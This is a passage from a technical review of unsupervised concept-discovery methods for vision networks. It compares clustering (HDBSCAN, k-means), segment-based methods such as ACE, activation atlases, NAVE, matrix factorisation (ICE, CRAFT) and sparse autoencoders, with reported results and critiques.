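In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Tuononen and colleagues counted the images that fit no group. They could not find the original code, so they wrote their own version of the procedure. They applied it to two late blocks of ResNet-50, conv4 and conv5, using a random 1% of ImageNet's training photographs (12,832 images) and smaller samples. They also ran it on their radio network, where each item is a simulated signal. The table shows the share of items left unclustered with averaged feature maps, leaf selection and a minimum group size of five.

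| Layer | 2,500 items | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, conv4 | 89.0% | 80.6% | 94.8% | | |
| ResNet-50, conv5 | 75.6% | 72.6% | 76.1% | | |
| Radio network, early block | 87.0% | 92.0% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Radio network, last block | 58.7% | 74.7% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 88.8% |

In conv4, only about 520 of 10,000 photographs belonged to a group. Since each group has at least five members, there were at most about 104 groups. In conv5, about 2,390 photographs did, so there were at most about 478 groups, fewer than half the number of classes in ImageNet.

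With their own preparation, the share of images left unclustered was slightly lower in two of the six ResNet-50 comparisons and higher in the other four, including all three for conv5.

For photographs, the share of images that fit no group shows no clear trend as the sample grows. In conv4 it falls by 8 percentage points and then rises by 14, which suggests that it depends partly on which images happen to be in the sample. For radio signals, the share that fit no group rises steadily. The number of signals in groups grew from about 325 to 1,040 in the early block, but the total number of signals grew sixteenfold.

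Leaf selection with a fixed minimum is a likely reason. A real group with sixteen times as many members is more likely to contain two accidental clumps of five. When it does, the group splits, leaf selection returns the clumps, and the members around them become unclustered. If this is right, raising the minimum along with the number of items should slow the increase.

These figures come from a reimplementation, and its trained weights may differ from the original ones because Bäuerle and colleagues used a different software framework. The share of photographs that belong to no group could have been lower in the original experiments. But the sample size, layers and settings follow the original closely, so it would be surprising if most of the original photographs had belonged to a group.

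### What happens when the settings change

Tuononen and colleagues then tried minimum group sizes from 3 to 19 with both selection rules. In ResNet-50, excess of mass consistently left out fewer photographs than leaf selection, and a minimum of three left out fewer than larger minimums. As the minimum rose, the number of groups fell with leaf selection but stayed more stable with excess of mass. With excess of mass, their new preparation performed better than it had with leaf selection and generally put more photographs in groups than simple averaging did, except in conv5 with a minimum of five.

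For the radio network, excess of mass and a small minimum also reduced the unclustered share. But the settings that reduced it most put nearly all the signals in one large group. The other groups were small and probably accidental. Persistence was close to zero, and so was DBCV, a score that compares the density inside groups with the density between them. The activations varied gradually with the amount of noise in the signal, so there may have been no separate groups to find.

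An unclustered share near zero can be the least informative result, because the share is zero when one group contains every image, and k-means produces a share of zero with any data. Tuononen and colleagues similarly write that putting many items in groups means little unless the groups are good.

The researchers also tried reducing the number of dimensions with UMAP before running HDBSCAN. UMAP describes each item with a few numbers while trying to keep neighbouring items close together. This step generally increased both the number of groups and the share of signals left unclustered. In a few configurations, the unclustered share dropped almost to zero. Unpooled, unscaled activations formed no groups without UMAP, but with it every signal sometimes joined a group. These successes appeared in one layer or at one setting and not in others. The researchers suspect that UMAP sometimes distorts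 the data in ways that happen to help HDBSCAN, and they kept it only for drawing maps.

### Whether a high unclustered share is a failure

Leaving an image ungrouped can be correct. If no other probe image produces a similar activation pattern, any group that includes the image would combine dissimilar images, as when k-means put 0.95 with the upper trio. A person naming such a group would be looking for a common property that does not exist.

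Leaving 95% of images ungrouped seriously limits what the groups can show about the layer as a whole. The groups in conv4 describe about one photograph in twenty, and these photographs may not be typical. Dense regions tend to contain images that resemble each other in many ways, such as one species photographed against one kind of background. A display that begins with the most persistent groups therefore starts with the neatest part of an already unusual selection. Partly for this reason, Tuononen and colleagues regard the high share of ungrouped images as a problem that hinders the search for meaningful concepts and reduces confidence in the groups that do form.

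How serious a problem the ungrouped images are depends on why they fit no group. One possible reason is a lack of similar images. A sample of 2,500 photographs contains two or three per ImageNet class, so many classes don't have the five images that a group needs. A sample of 10,000 has about ten per class. Groups in late layers tend to match the classes, so if too few images per class were the main cause, the share of ungrouped images in conv5 should have fallen considerably with the larger sample. It rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.1%. Rarer combinations, such as a particular species in snow, could still have too few examples.

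The share of images that fit no group depends partly on the selection rule, because excess of mass lowers it without any change to the images or the network. Whether this helps depends on the groups that absorb the extra images. A group of vans that becomes a group of vehicles is less specific but still usable, whereas one that grows to include most things photographed outdoors makes the interpretation worse.

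A photograph that fits no group in one layer may still fit one a few layers later. Bäuerle and colleagues found that some photographs belong to groups from the early layers onwards, while others join groups only in late layers. They suggest that some concepts combine features shared by many kinds of image, which already form groups early, while others consist of images with few low-level features in common.

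If none of these changes helps, the images may vary gradually, with no gaps between one kind and the next. For example, in the radio network, leaf selection leaves most items out, and excess of mass puts nearly all of them in one group. HDBSCAN cannot represent a smooth range from noisy to clear, so either result hides the main structure.

Leaving images out is still better than forcing them into groups, as long as the share of images left out appears next to the groups. This share is easy to compute because the hdbscan library labels unclustered items −1, and those labels can be counted. It also helps to look at a random sample of the unclustered images. If a layer has a group of six zebra photographs and seven more are among the unclustered images, the group shows only one dense patch of zebra photographs, which isn't enough to support a claim about how the layer treats zebras in general.

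### Grouping by which activations are on

In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) start from one image and look for others that the network processes in a similar way, rather than dividing up the whole set of images. They record only whether each activation is on (above zero) or off, not how strong it is.

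The difference between two images is then the number of activations that are on in one and off in the other, known as the Hamming distance. The patterns (5, 5, 0) and (9, 1, 0) have a distance of 0, because the same two activations are on. The patterns (5, 5, 0) and (5, 5, 0.1) have a distance of 1. With this distance, the channels don't need to be scaled, but a very weak activation counts as much as a very strong one.

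The method uses on-off states because they determine which linear formula is applied by layers that replace negative values with zero. The formula stays the same until an activation switches on or off. Two images with the same on-off states in all later layers therefore go through exactly the same linear calculation from that point to the output, and images with nearly the same states go through similar ones.

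The method builds a group in three stages:

1. It takes the target image and its nearest neighbours by Hamming distance, usually 5 to 10 images in total.
2. It finds activations with the same state in all of these images. From those, it selects the ones whose state is least common among the remaining images, usually 9 to 15.
3. It collects every image that matches all the selected states.

Suppose an activation is on in all eight images near the target and in 10% of the others. The difference is 90 percentage points, so the method selects it before an activation that is on in all eight and in 70% of the others, a difference of 30 points. Selecting more activations makes the group narrower, and starting from more neighbours makes it broader.

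Any image can be a target, and each target belongs to its own group, so no image is left unclustered. The method returns a group even for an image whose nearest neighbours are quite far away, which HDBSCAN would leave out. Two targets' groups can overlap.

Chang and colleagues tested the groups on photographs of pets, using networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, without breed labels. For 50 target images, they measured the proportion of each group that belonged to the target's breed. The table compares the full method with taking the nearest images under three distance measures.

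| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with on-off states | 35.1% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| Nearest images, on-off states | 30.3% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Nearest images, cosine distance | 25.0% | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| Nearest images, Euclidean distance | 18.3% | 16.6% | 27.5% |

Comparing on-off states gave better groups than either of the other distances in all three networks. The selection stage improved them further, although in MobileNetV2 it did equally well when it started from neighbours chosen by cosine distance. About six in ten members of a group belong to another breed, but the collection contains 37 breeds, so random images would match only about 3% of the time.

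Bäuerle and colleagues use Euclidean distance on pooled and scaled activations, which the test does not include. Strong channels and differences in location may have caused much of the poor Euclidean result. The on-off comparison also keeps location information, because it treats the same channel at two positions as two separate activations.

The two approaches suit different tasks. Starting from a target is useful for understanding a particular image, such as one that the network got wrong. Chang and colleagues examine a French bulldog that a network labelled as a saluki, a long-legged hunting dog. By comparing its group with correctly labelled bulldogs, they trace the mistake to the bulldog's long legs. Getting an overview of a layer this way would require choosing many targets and combining the overlapping groups, and the choice of targets would influence the overview.

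### Settings, symptoms and remedies

The remedies below follow from the experiments and worked examples above. You can see which change had an effect by changing one setting at a time and using the same images.

| Setting | Symptom | What to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups in k-means | Unrelated images share a group, or several groups look the same | Other values of k and several random starts, or HDBSCAN | A high silhouette shows compact groups, which may still have no clear meaning |
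| Fixed distance in DBSCAN | One huge group, or hardly any groups | HDBSCAN, which can select groups at different densities | The result now depends on the selection rule |
| Leaf selection | Most images are unclustered and the groups are very small | Excess of mass | Groups may become too broad to name |
| Excess of mass | One group contains nearly everything | Leaf selection, and a check of persistence | The images may vary gradually, with no separate groups |
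| Minimum group size too high | A property known to be in the images has no group | A lower minimum, or more images with that property | Very small groups are more likely to be accidental |
| Minimum group size too low | Many tiny groups show the same thing | A higher minimum | Rare properties may disappear |
| Number of images | The number of groups keeps rising as images are added | A minimum that rises with the number of images | Counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable |
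| Unpooled, unscaled activations | No image joins any group | Pooling and scaling before grouping | Pooling discards location |
| UMAP before grouping | The unclustered share changes sharply between similar settings | Grouping without UMAP, which can still serve for drawing maps | Groups visible on the map may come from distortion |

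## Grouping parts of images

k-means and HDBSCAN put a photograph in one group at most, even if it shows both a dog and a lawn. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to grass, and the dog fills half the picture. Positions on the dog produce (10, 0), positions on the lawn produce (0, 10), and the average over the whole image is (5, 5). That average is equally far from a close-up of a dog, (10, 0), and an empty lawn, (0, 10), so the photograph may join neither. If each position is a separate item, the dog positions can join the close-up and the grass positions can join the lawn.

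Groups of positions are also easier to check by eye, because colouring a group's positions in the photograph shows which part of the picture it refers to. If a group instead contains whole images of dogs on lawns, the viewer has to guess whether the images were grouped because of the dogs or the lawns.

One drawback is the number of items to group, which reaches 1.96 million for 10,000 images because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 196 positions per image. Neighbouring positions also depend on nearly the same pixels, so five positions on one dog can form a group even if no other photograph contains anything similar. The number of photographs in a group is therefore more informative than the number of positions.

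Researchers get the activations for part of an image in two ways. They can cut the part out and run it through the network alone, which removes its surroundings but gives the network an unnatural input. Or they can run the whole image and take the activations at one position, which keeps the input natural but lets the surroundings influence the activations.

### Cutting out segments with ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut the parts out. Their method, ACE, takes images of one class and looks for parts that recur in them. They applied it to Inception V3 and 100 ImageNet classes, one class at a time:

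1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Divide each image with SLIC, a fast algorithm that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Do this three times, to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. The different sizes are meant to capture textures, object parts and whole objects.
3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, run it through the network alone, and record its activations in a late layer.
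4. Group the segments with k-means, using Euclidean distance and k = 25.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and discard the others.
6. Discard groups that are too small or come from too few images.

A further step scores how much each remaining group matters for the class. The researchers chose the layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. They also tried DBSCAN and affinity propagation, but k-means followed by trimming gave the best results.

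ACE's trimming discards at least 86% of the segments. Each image yields 145 segments, so a class has 7,250, and 25 groups of 40 can hold at most 1,000 of them. HDBSCAN left a similar share of photographs unclustered in ResNet-50, but ACE's share follows mainly from the fixed limit of 40 segments per group, so it doesn't indicate how many segments lacked similar ones.

Step 6 is meant to remove groups of near-copies from one picture. A photograph of a police van on a lawn can yield many similar pieces of grass, which form a group even if no other police van stands on grass. Asphalt appears in nearly every police van photograph, so its group stays. The step keeps a group if its segments come from more than half of the 50 images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. The paper describes trimming the groups first, but these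 counts must refer to the groups before trimming, because a trimmed group has at most 40 segments.

The surviving groups included asphalt, car windows and human faces. Resizing helped ACE group two car windows together although one was twice as large as the other. Some groups seemed to be duplicates. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three groups, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently. The fixed k could also cause duplicates, because k-means has to split similar parts into separate groups if a class has fewer than 25 distinct kinds of part. Lambert and colleagues point out that ACE can include irrelevant pieces of background, which is one reason it needs to remove outliers.

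### Why cut-out segments can mislead

A segment that covers an eightieth of an image has to be enlarged about nine times in each direction to fill the input, which blurs it. The segment may also be stretched out of proportion, according to the paper's main text, or surrounded by grey padding, according to its appendix. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so two segments may have similar activations because both are blurred or both are thin shapes on grey. Ghorbani and colleagues report that resizing works well in practice, but that their similarity measure works best for networks that tolerate changes in scale and proportions.

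Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, found signs of a serious problem in CONE-SHAP, a related method that also runs SLIC segments through the network. They trained a separate classifier to predict an image's label from only the groups that CONE-SHAP found in it. This classifier was right for 10.4% of the images in STL-10, which has ten classes, and for 1.1% of those in a collection covering 200 bird species. Guessing would give 10% and 0.5%, while the ResNet-50 under study scored 87.6% and 56.8%.

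The researchers suggest that the cut-out segments were too unlike the training images for the method to assign them to the right groups. They did not test this explanation separately or test ACE. CRAFT, which learns concepts from enlarged square crops and needs no fill colour, scored 88.6% and 57.2% in the same comparison. The fill and the cut outline may therefore do more harm than the enlargement.

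Another problem with SLIC is that it divides the image by colour, while the layer under study may divide it differently. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses the network's own activations to find the segments. It starts at the deepest layer of interest, groups positions with similar activations within each image, and then divides those regions using the activations of earlier layers. On photographs of tow trucks, this method found separate groups for wheels and asphalt in one layer of VGG-16, and a group for wheels on the road in the next.

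Once they have the outlines, Kowal and colleagues still cut out the segments, set everything around them to zero, enlarge them and run them through the network again, because activations taken directly from the whole image could contain information from outside the segment. Their method corrects the source of the outlines, but the network still receives unnatural images.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method that keeps each segment at its original size and place and tries to remove the surroundings without filling the gap with a colour. HU-MCD outlines segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects, and keeps those that cover at least 1% of the image. It then uses a technique from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), which passes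 the image and a mask together through the network being interpreted. After each layer, the technique keeps the activations that depend on the visible part of the image and discards those that depend only on the hidden part.

The edge of the segment remains difficult because filter windows there cover both visible and hidden pixels. The original technique fills the hidden side with averages of nearby visible pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues found this unsuitable for accurate outlines, since a car tyre surrounded by its own colour can lose its shape. They start masking only after the first convolutional layer, so that layer's 7 by 7 windows include a narrow band around the segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it first, because the hole in a cut-out lawn could otherwise reveal the shape of a dog. They call the solution pragmatic, not flawless, but report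 that people understood its concepts better than those of earlier methods.

Better outlines can also limit what the groups show. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. ConceptScope offers a competing method, so it isn't a neutral source, but the criticism is plausible. If a segmentation model outlines a whole aircraft and never a patch of its surface, there is no separate segment of surface texture to group.

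### Laying out positions in an activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* leaves the images whole. Its procedure for InceptionV1 has four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
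3. Draw a grid over the map and average the original vectors in each cell.
4. Turn each average into a synthetic picture.

Each photograph contributes only one position, so a picture of a dog on a lawn adds to the map's dogs or its grass, but not both. Other photographs contribute the missing part, so both appear on the map. A sample of 100,000 positions was often enough.

Unlike ACE, an atlas covers all classes at once, so it can show parts that classes share. In a middle layer, animal heads lie near fur, followed by legs standing on the ground, bare ground, sand and water. The same water region supports the labels "seashore", "starfish" and "sea lion". Sand and water are separate in this layer, but a later layer has a region that combines them and supports the label "sandbar".

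The map can't preserve all the distances between vectors. For example, four activation vectors can all be equally far from one another, which is impossible for four points on a flat surface. Neighbours on the map may therefore be less similar than their positions suggest. The paper traces a path across the map from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but cautions that such paths are smooth only on the map and may run differently through the original activations.

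The averages can also mislead. If a cell contains the vectors (9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 9), their average is (4.5, 1, 4.5), which may not match any position in any photograph. The picture made from it would then blend two features that never occur together. The cell that seemed to combine a baseball with a shark's mouth proved informative when tested, but most cells have not been tested this way.

The grid also has arbitrary borders, so two nearly identical vectors can fall in different cells. Averaging the vectors in a large cell can hide a rare feature. t-SNE, another algorithm for drawing such maps, can produce a different layout from UMAP. Similar features appear in unrelated locations in the atlases of two layers, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

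They tried k-means and DBSCAN instead of the map and grid. They argue that the centres of k-means groups lie close to real activations by definition, which the cell averages do not guarantee. But k-means doesn't guarantee it either, as the centre at 0.595 in the earlier example was close to none of its members. They found the pictures from these methods less clear and harder to interpret, and they wanted a map that users could zoom into. These are good reasons for choosing a browsing tool, but a clear picture isn't evidence that the vectors used to make it belong together.

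*TopoAct* (2019) instead forms the groups before flattening anything. It sorts 300,000 activation vectors by length, divides them into overlapping ranges, and runs DBSCAN on the original vectors within each range. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and a line connects two groups that share vectors. Drawing the graph on a screen still distorts distances, but this can't change which vectors are in a group or which groups are connected. The method still has the weakness of DBSCAN's single fixed distance.

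The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that branches in these graphs corresponded to different features of the images. It also describes later work that uses every position in an image, so that a dog and the lawn under it can both appear in the graph.

### Dividing an image with NAVE

An atlas shows what a layer represents across many images but not where each feature lies in a given photograph. Boubekki and colleagues designed Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE) to divide a photograph into regions that the network treats alike. The method combines activations from several blocks, which are series of layers:

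1. Run the images through the network and record the feature maps after each chosen block.
2. Enlarge the smaller grids of the deeper blocks to match the grid of the shallowest chosen block.
3. At each position, divide each block's vector by its length.
4. Multiply that vector by C₁ / (1 + C), where C is the number of channels in its block and C₁ the number in the shallowest chosen block.
5. Join the vectors from all the blocks into one long vector per position.
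6. Group these vectors with k-means and colour each position by its group.

The deeper blocks supply more abstract features, and the shallower ones supply finer outlines. The researchers recommend using the last three blocks for networks smaller than ResNet-34 and the last two for ResNet-50 and larger. They also advise fitting k-means to many images of one class and reusing the cluster centres, because groups found separately in two photographs don't necessarily correspond to each other.

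Step 4 favours the shallower blocks, because every vector already has a length of 1 after step 3. Boubekki and colleagues, however, describe the two steps as a way to balance blocks with different numbers of channels. In ResNet-18, the last three blocks have 128, 256 and 512 channels, which gives factors of about 0.99, 0.50 and 0.25. The shallowest of the three can therefore contribute about sixteen times as much to squared distances as the deepest.

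Their results with ResNet-50 don't clearly favour this scaling. When they used three blocks and left out step 4, a classifier based on the groups improved from 86.2% to 90.2% on STL-10. But on another collection, the share of images in which a group outlined an object well enough fell from 60.5% to 59.3%.

The coloured maps are often easy to recognise. In a chest X-ray, NAVE put both lungs in one group although they are mirror images and don't touch. In a photograph of a bird, it grouped scattered pieces of background together. Maps from the last block alone were coarse, and adding earlier blocks made the scene clearer. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), the method that HU-MCD builds on, also groups position vectors, but Grobrügge and colleagues criticise its maps as blocky because the grid doesn't follow the edges of objects.

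Enlarging a deep block's grid adds no detail, so NAVE's sharper outlines come from the shallower blocks, which follow edges in the picture more closely. A neat outline around a bird therefore doesn't show that the deepest block separates the bird from its background that precisely.

The groups can also be hard to name. In a bird example from the paper's 2025 version, one group contains heads, tails and a watermark. These positions have similar activations, but "bird part" doesn't describe the watermark. They may share something simpler, such as fine lines with strong contrast. There may also be too few groups, since NAVE has to assign every position to one. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph without a bird would show whether its group depends on a bird being nearby.

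### What a position contains besides its own patch

The activations at each position depend on more of the image than the cell coloured for it on the map. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each position depends on a patch 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of the patch usually have more influence, but a position on a lawn can still carry information about a dog elsewhere in the patch. A group that looks like grass on the map may therefore represent grass near an animal.

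Boubekki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They added a small black box, at a random place, to every training image without pneumonia, so the network could use the box as a shortcut. When they applied NAVE to a test image with a box, the group associated with the box covered a much larger area than the box. The groups for the lungs and the rest of the image changed little.

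The overlapping patches make this spread possible but don't fully explain it. In networks trained without the boxes, adding a box to a test image left the map unchanged for one X-ray and altered it for another. Training therefore seems to affect how strongly a mark influences the positions around it. The researchers show only two X-rays, so it isn't clear how common the effect is or how large it usually is.

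One way to test a supposed grass group is to replace the dog with more lawn and run the whole image again. If the surrounding grass positions change group, the dog was part of the reason they were in the original group. The edited image is closer to a natural photograph than a cut-out segment would be, as long as the replacement looks realistic.

If the goal is to learn how the network responds to grass alone, the dog's influence is an error, and the masking used by HU-MCD is a reasonable way to remove it. But when the network classifies the photograph, its later layers receive activations that already mix the grass with the dog. Removing that mixture can make a group easier to name but less accurate as a description of what the network uses.

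## Letting one part of an image belong to several groups

Grouping positions instead of whole photographs separates a dog from the lawn around it, but a single position can still show both. Suppose that in a layer with three channels, fur alone produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and grass alone produces (0, 3, 1). A position where a dog's leg stands in grass might produce the sum, (2, 3, 2). If k-means has one centre at the fur activations and one at the grass activations, it assigns this position to grass, because the grass centre is 2.24 away and the fur centre is 3.16 away. The assignment leaves out the fur, although fur contributes as much to the activations here as it does at a position with fur alone.

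Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders avoid this by describing each position as a weighted sum of directions. The position in this example is a sum of fur and grass in equal amounts.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Put the activations into a table A, with one row per position (or per image) and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables such that

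A ≈ UW, with no negative entries in U or W.

Each row of W is a direction. Each row of U lists how much of every direction one position contains. The user chooses the number of directions, and the algorithm minimises the sum of squared differences between A and UW. With the fur and grass directions above, three positions look like this:

| Activations | Amount of fur | Amount of grass | Nearest centre | Distance to it |
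|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | fur | 2.24 |
| (2, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 | grass | 2.24 |
| (1, 3, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | grass | 1.12 |

NMF reconstructs all three exactly. k-means also represents (4, 0, 2) poorly, because although it contains only fur, at double strength, it is as far from the fur centre as the mixed position is from the grass centre.

The algorithm usually holds W fixed and finds the best U, then holds U fixed and improves W, and repeats. Like k-means, it can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

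Without negative entries, directions can only add to each other, so a position can't be described as "dog minus grass", which would be hard to show in pictures. The method also requires activations without negative values, which many convolutional layers produce.

Several pairs of tables can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose every position with fur also contains some grass, and the data consist of (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3). The fur and grass directions fit these exactly, since the first is one part fur plus one part grass and the second is two parts fur plus one part grass. But the algorithm could also fit the data exactly by returning (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3) themselves as the two directions. The activations provide no basis for preferring the version a person would find natural. In this example, adding photographs of a dog indoors and of an empty lawn would settle the choice.

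### Factorising positions with ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, revised ACE. Their version, ICE, leaves the images whole instead of cutting out segments, and factorises the positions:

1. Run training images of one class through the network and record the activations of the last convolutional layer.
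2. Put the vectors from all positions in all images into one table and factorise it.
3. For each direction, average its amounts over each image. Show the images with the highest averages, and highlight the positions where the amount is more than halfway between its lowest and highest value.
4. For a new image, keep the directions fixed and calculate only the amounts.

The name refers to a check that is not possible with ACE. Multiplying U by W gives approximate activations, which can be run through the rest of the network. If the predictions change, the directions leave out information that the network uses. ACE discards most segments, so it has no complete set of activations to run through the network.

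The researchers ran this check on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 directions per class. They counted only the top five classes as possible answers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, preserved the predictions best. NMF came close, though the gap widened as the number of directions grew. K-means was worst. With 30 or more directions, accuracy fell by about 2 to 5% when the networks used activations rebuilt by NMF or PCA.

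They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five sets of example pictures, each set showing one direction. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People understood NMF directions better than PCA directions in all three cases. The difference between NMF and k-means was statistically significant only for Inception V3. The study had about 17 people per cell of this table, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The k-means baseline grouped positions rather than cut-out segments, so we can't conclude much about ACE itself from this result.

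### Factorising crops with CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises crops of images instead of single positions. It takes rectangular crops from images that the network assigns to a class and enlarges them to the input size. These images include ones the network misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels. Many networks are trained on such crops, so they are a less unnatural input than a segment surrounded by grey. *CRAFT* averages each feature map, which gives one row per crop, and factorises the resulting table. It calculates the amounts for a new image, or a whole photograph, as in ICE.

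For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50V2, the directions appeared to show the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. A crop of a saw held against someone's leg can belong to both the blade and jeans groups, whereas k-means would assign it to only one. CRAFT uses separate importance scores to estimate whether the network needs the jeans to recognise a chainsaw.

ICE, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses the same directions for all positions in an image. This doesn't fit the criticism by Fel, Picard and colleagues that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Activations near the edge may differ somewhat, but the factorisation doesn't force them into a different direction. ICE also produces a map of each direction without an extra step, while CRAFT averages over positions and then has to trace the amount of each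 direction back to the pixels.

CRAFT's main addition is a recursive step for directions that are hard to interpret. Deep layers tend to merge different features of one class, since the network has to give them the same label. An earlier layer may still represent them separately. To split a direction, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those. This produces narrower directions, which can be split again in the same way. Recursion partly removes the need to choose a single layer, although someone still has to decide which directions to split and how far back to go.

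The researchers tested this step on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different direction. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original directions and 74.8% with the narrower ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The others improved from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was just statistically significant.

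In another task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the broad set or the narrower one. They chose the narrower set about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the earlier layer holds a separate feature, because almost any way of selecting crops similar to the one shown would make the narrower set seem a better fit.

### k-means as a factorisation with one active entry

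*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that all these methods minimise the same error, ‖A − UW‖², and differ only in their constraints on U and W.

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros |
| PCA | The directions are at right angles to each other |
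| NMF | U and W contain no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network calculates U from A, and each row has few active entries |

In k-means, the single 1 in a position's row selects a row of W, which is the centre of its group. The position (2, 3, 2) gets the row (0, 1), so its reconstruction is the grass centre and its squared error is 5. NMF gives it the row (1, 1), which reduces the error to zero.

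This also explains part of the fidelity ranking in ICE. If the activations contain no negative values, neither do their averages, so every k-means solution satisfies the constraints of NMF. The best NMF solution therefore can't have a larger error than the best k-means solution with the same number of directions.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured this on the last layer of three convolutional networks (EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2) and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Lower values are better for the error and the change between image samples.

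| Measure | Network | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Relative error | ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Share of zeros in U | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Share of zeros in U | ResNet-50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Share of zeros in U | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Change between image samples | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
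| Change between image samples | ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Change between image samples | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

(The paper describes the share of zeros as the share of non-zero entries, but the values for k-means only make sense as a share of zeros.)

NMF is nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. But its descriptions are usually more complicated than a mix of two directions, such as fur and grass. K-means has exactly one nonzero entry per row, so its 95% zeros implies about 20 directions. With 20 directions, NMF uses an average of about 11 to describe an item in ResNet-50 and about 6 in EfficientNetV2. Looking only at the strongest two would miss much of the description.

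Some of the stability of k-means may also come from how it is measured, which is by comparing the angles between directions found in different image samples. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that directions close to the average of the data will seem stable by this measure, regardless of how they were found, unless the average is subtracted first. The warning is about a type of sparse autoencoder, but it seems to apply to k-means too, because k-means centres within one class are averages of similar, non-negative activations.

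Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, allow overlapping groups without reconstructing the activations. Each group has its own detector, which gives each position a membership between 0 and 1. The memberships don't have to add up to 1, so a position can belong almost fully to both fur and grass. Training favours few memberships per position and penalises groups that take in too many positions. In the researchers' own comparison, their directions often score much better on interpretability than those of PCA and NMF.

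### How a sparse autoencoder works

ICE and CRAFT usually learn a short list of directions for one class. A sparse autoencoder learns a much longer list, often several times the number of channels, from images of all classes. Only a few of these directions should be active at each position. This design is meant to separate the features that polysemantic channels mix.

The network has two parts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write them in a standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of entries z, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

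z = max(0, E(x − b₀) + b₁)

x̂ = Dz + b₂

E and D are tables of learned weights, and the b terms are learned constants. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of z is its amount. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes every active entry in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

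The penalty only works if the directions have a fixed length or the formula accounts for their length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every entry and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

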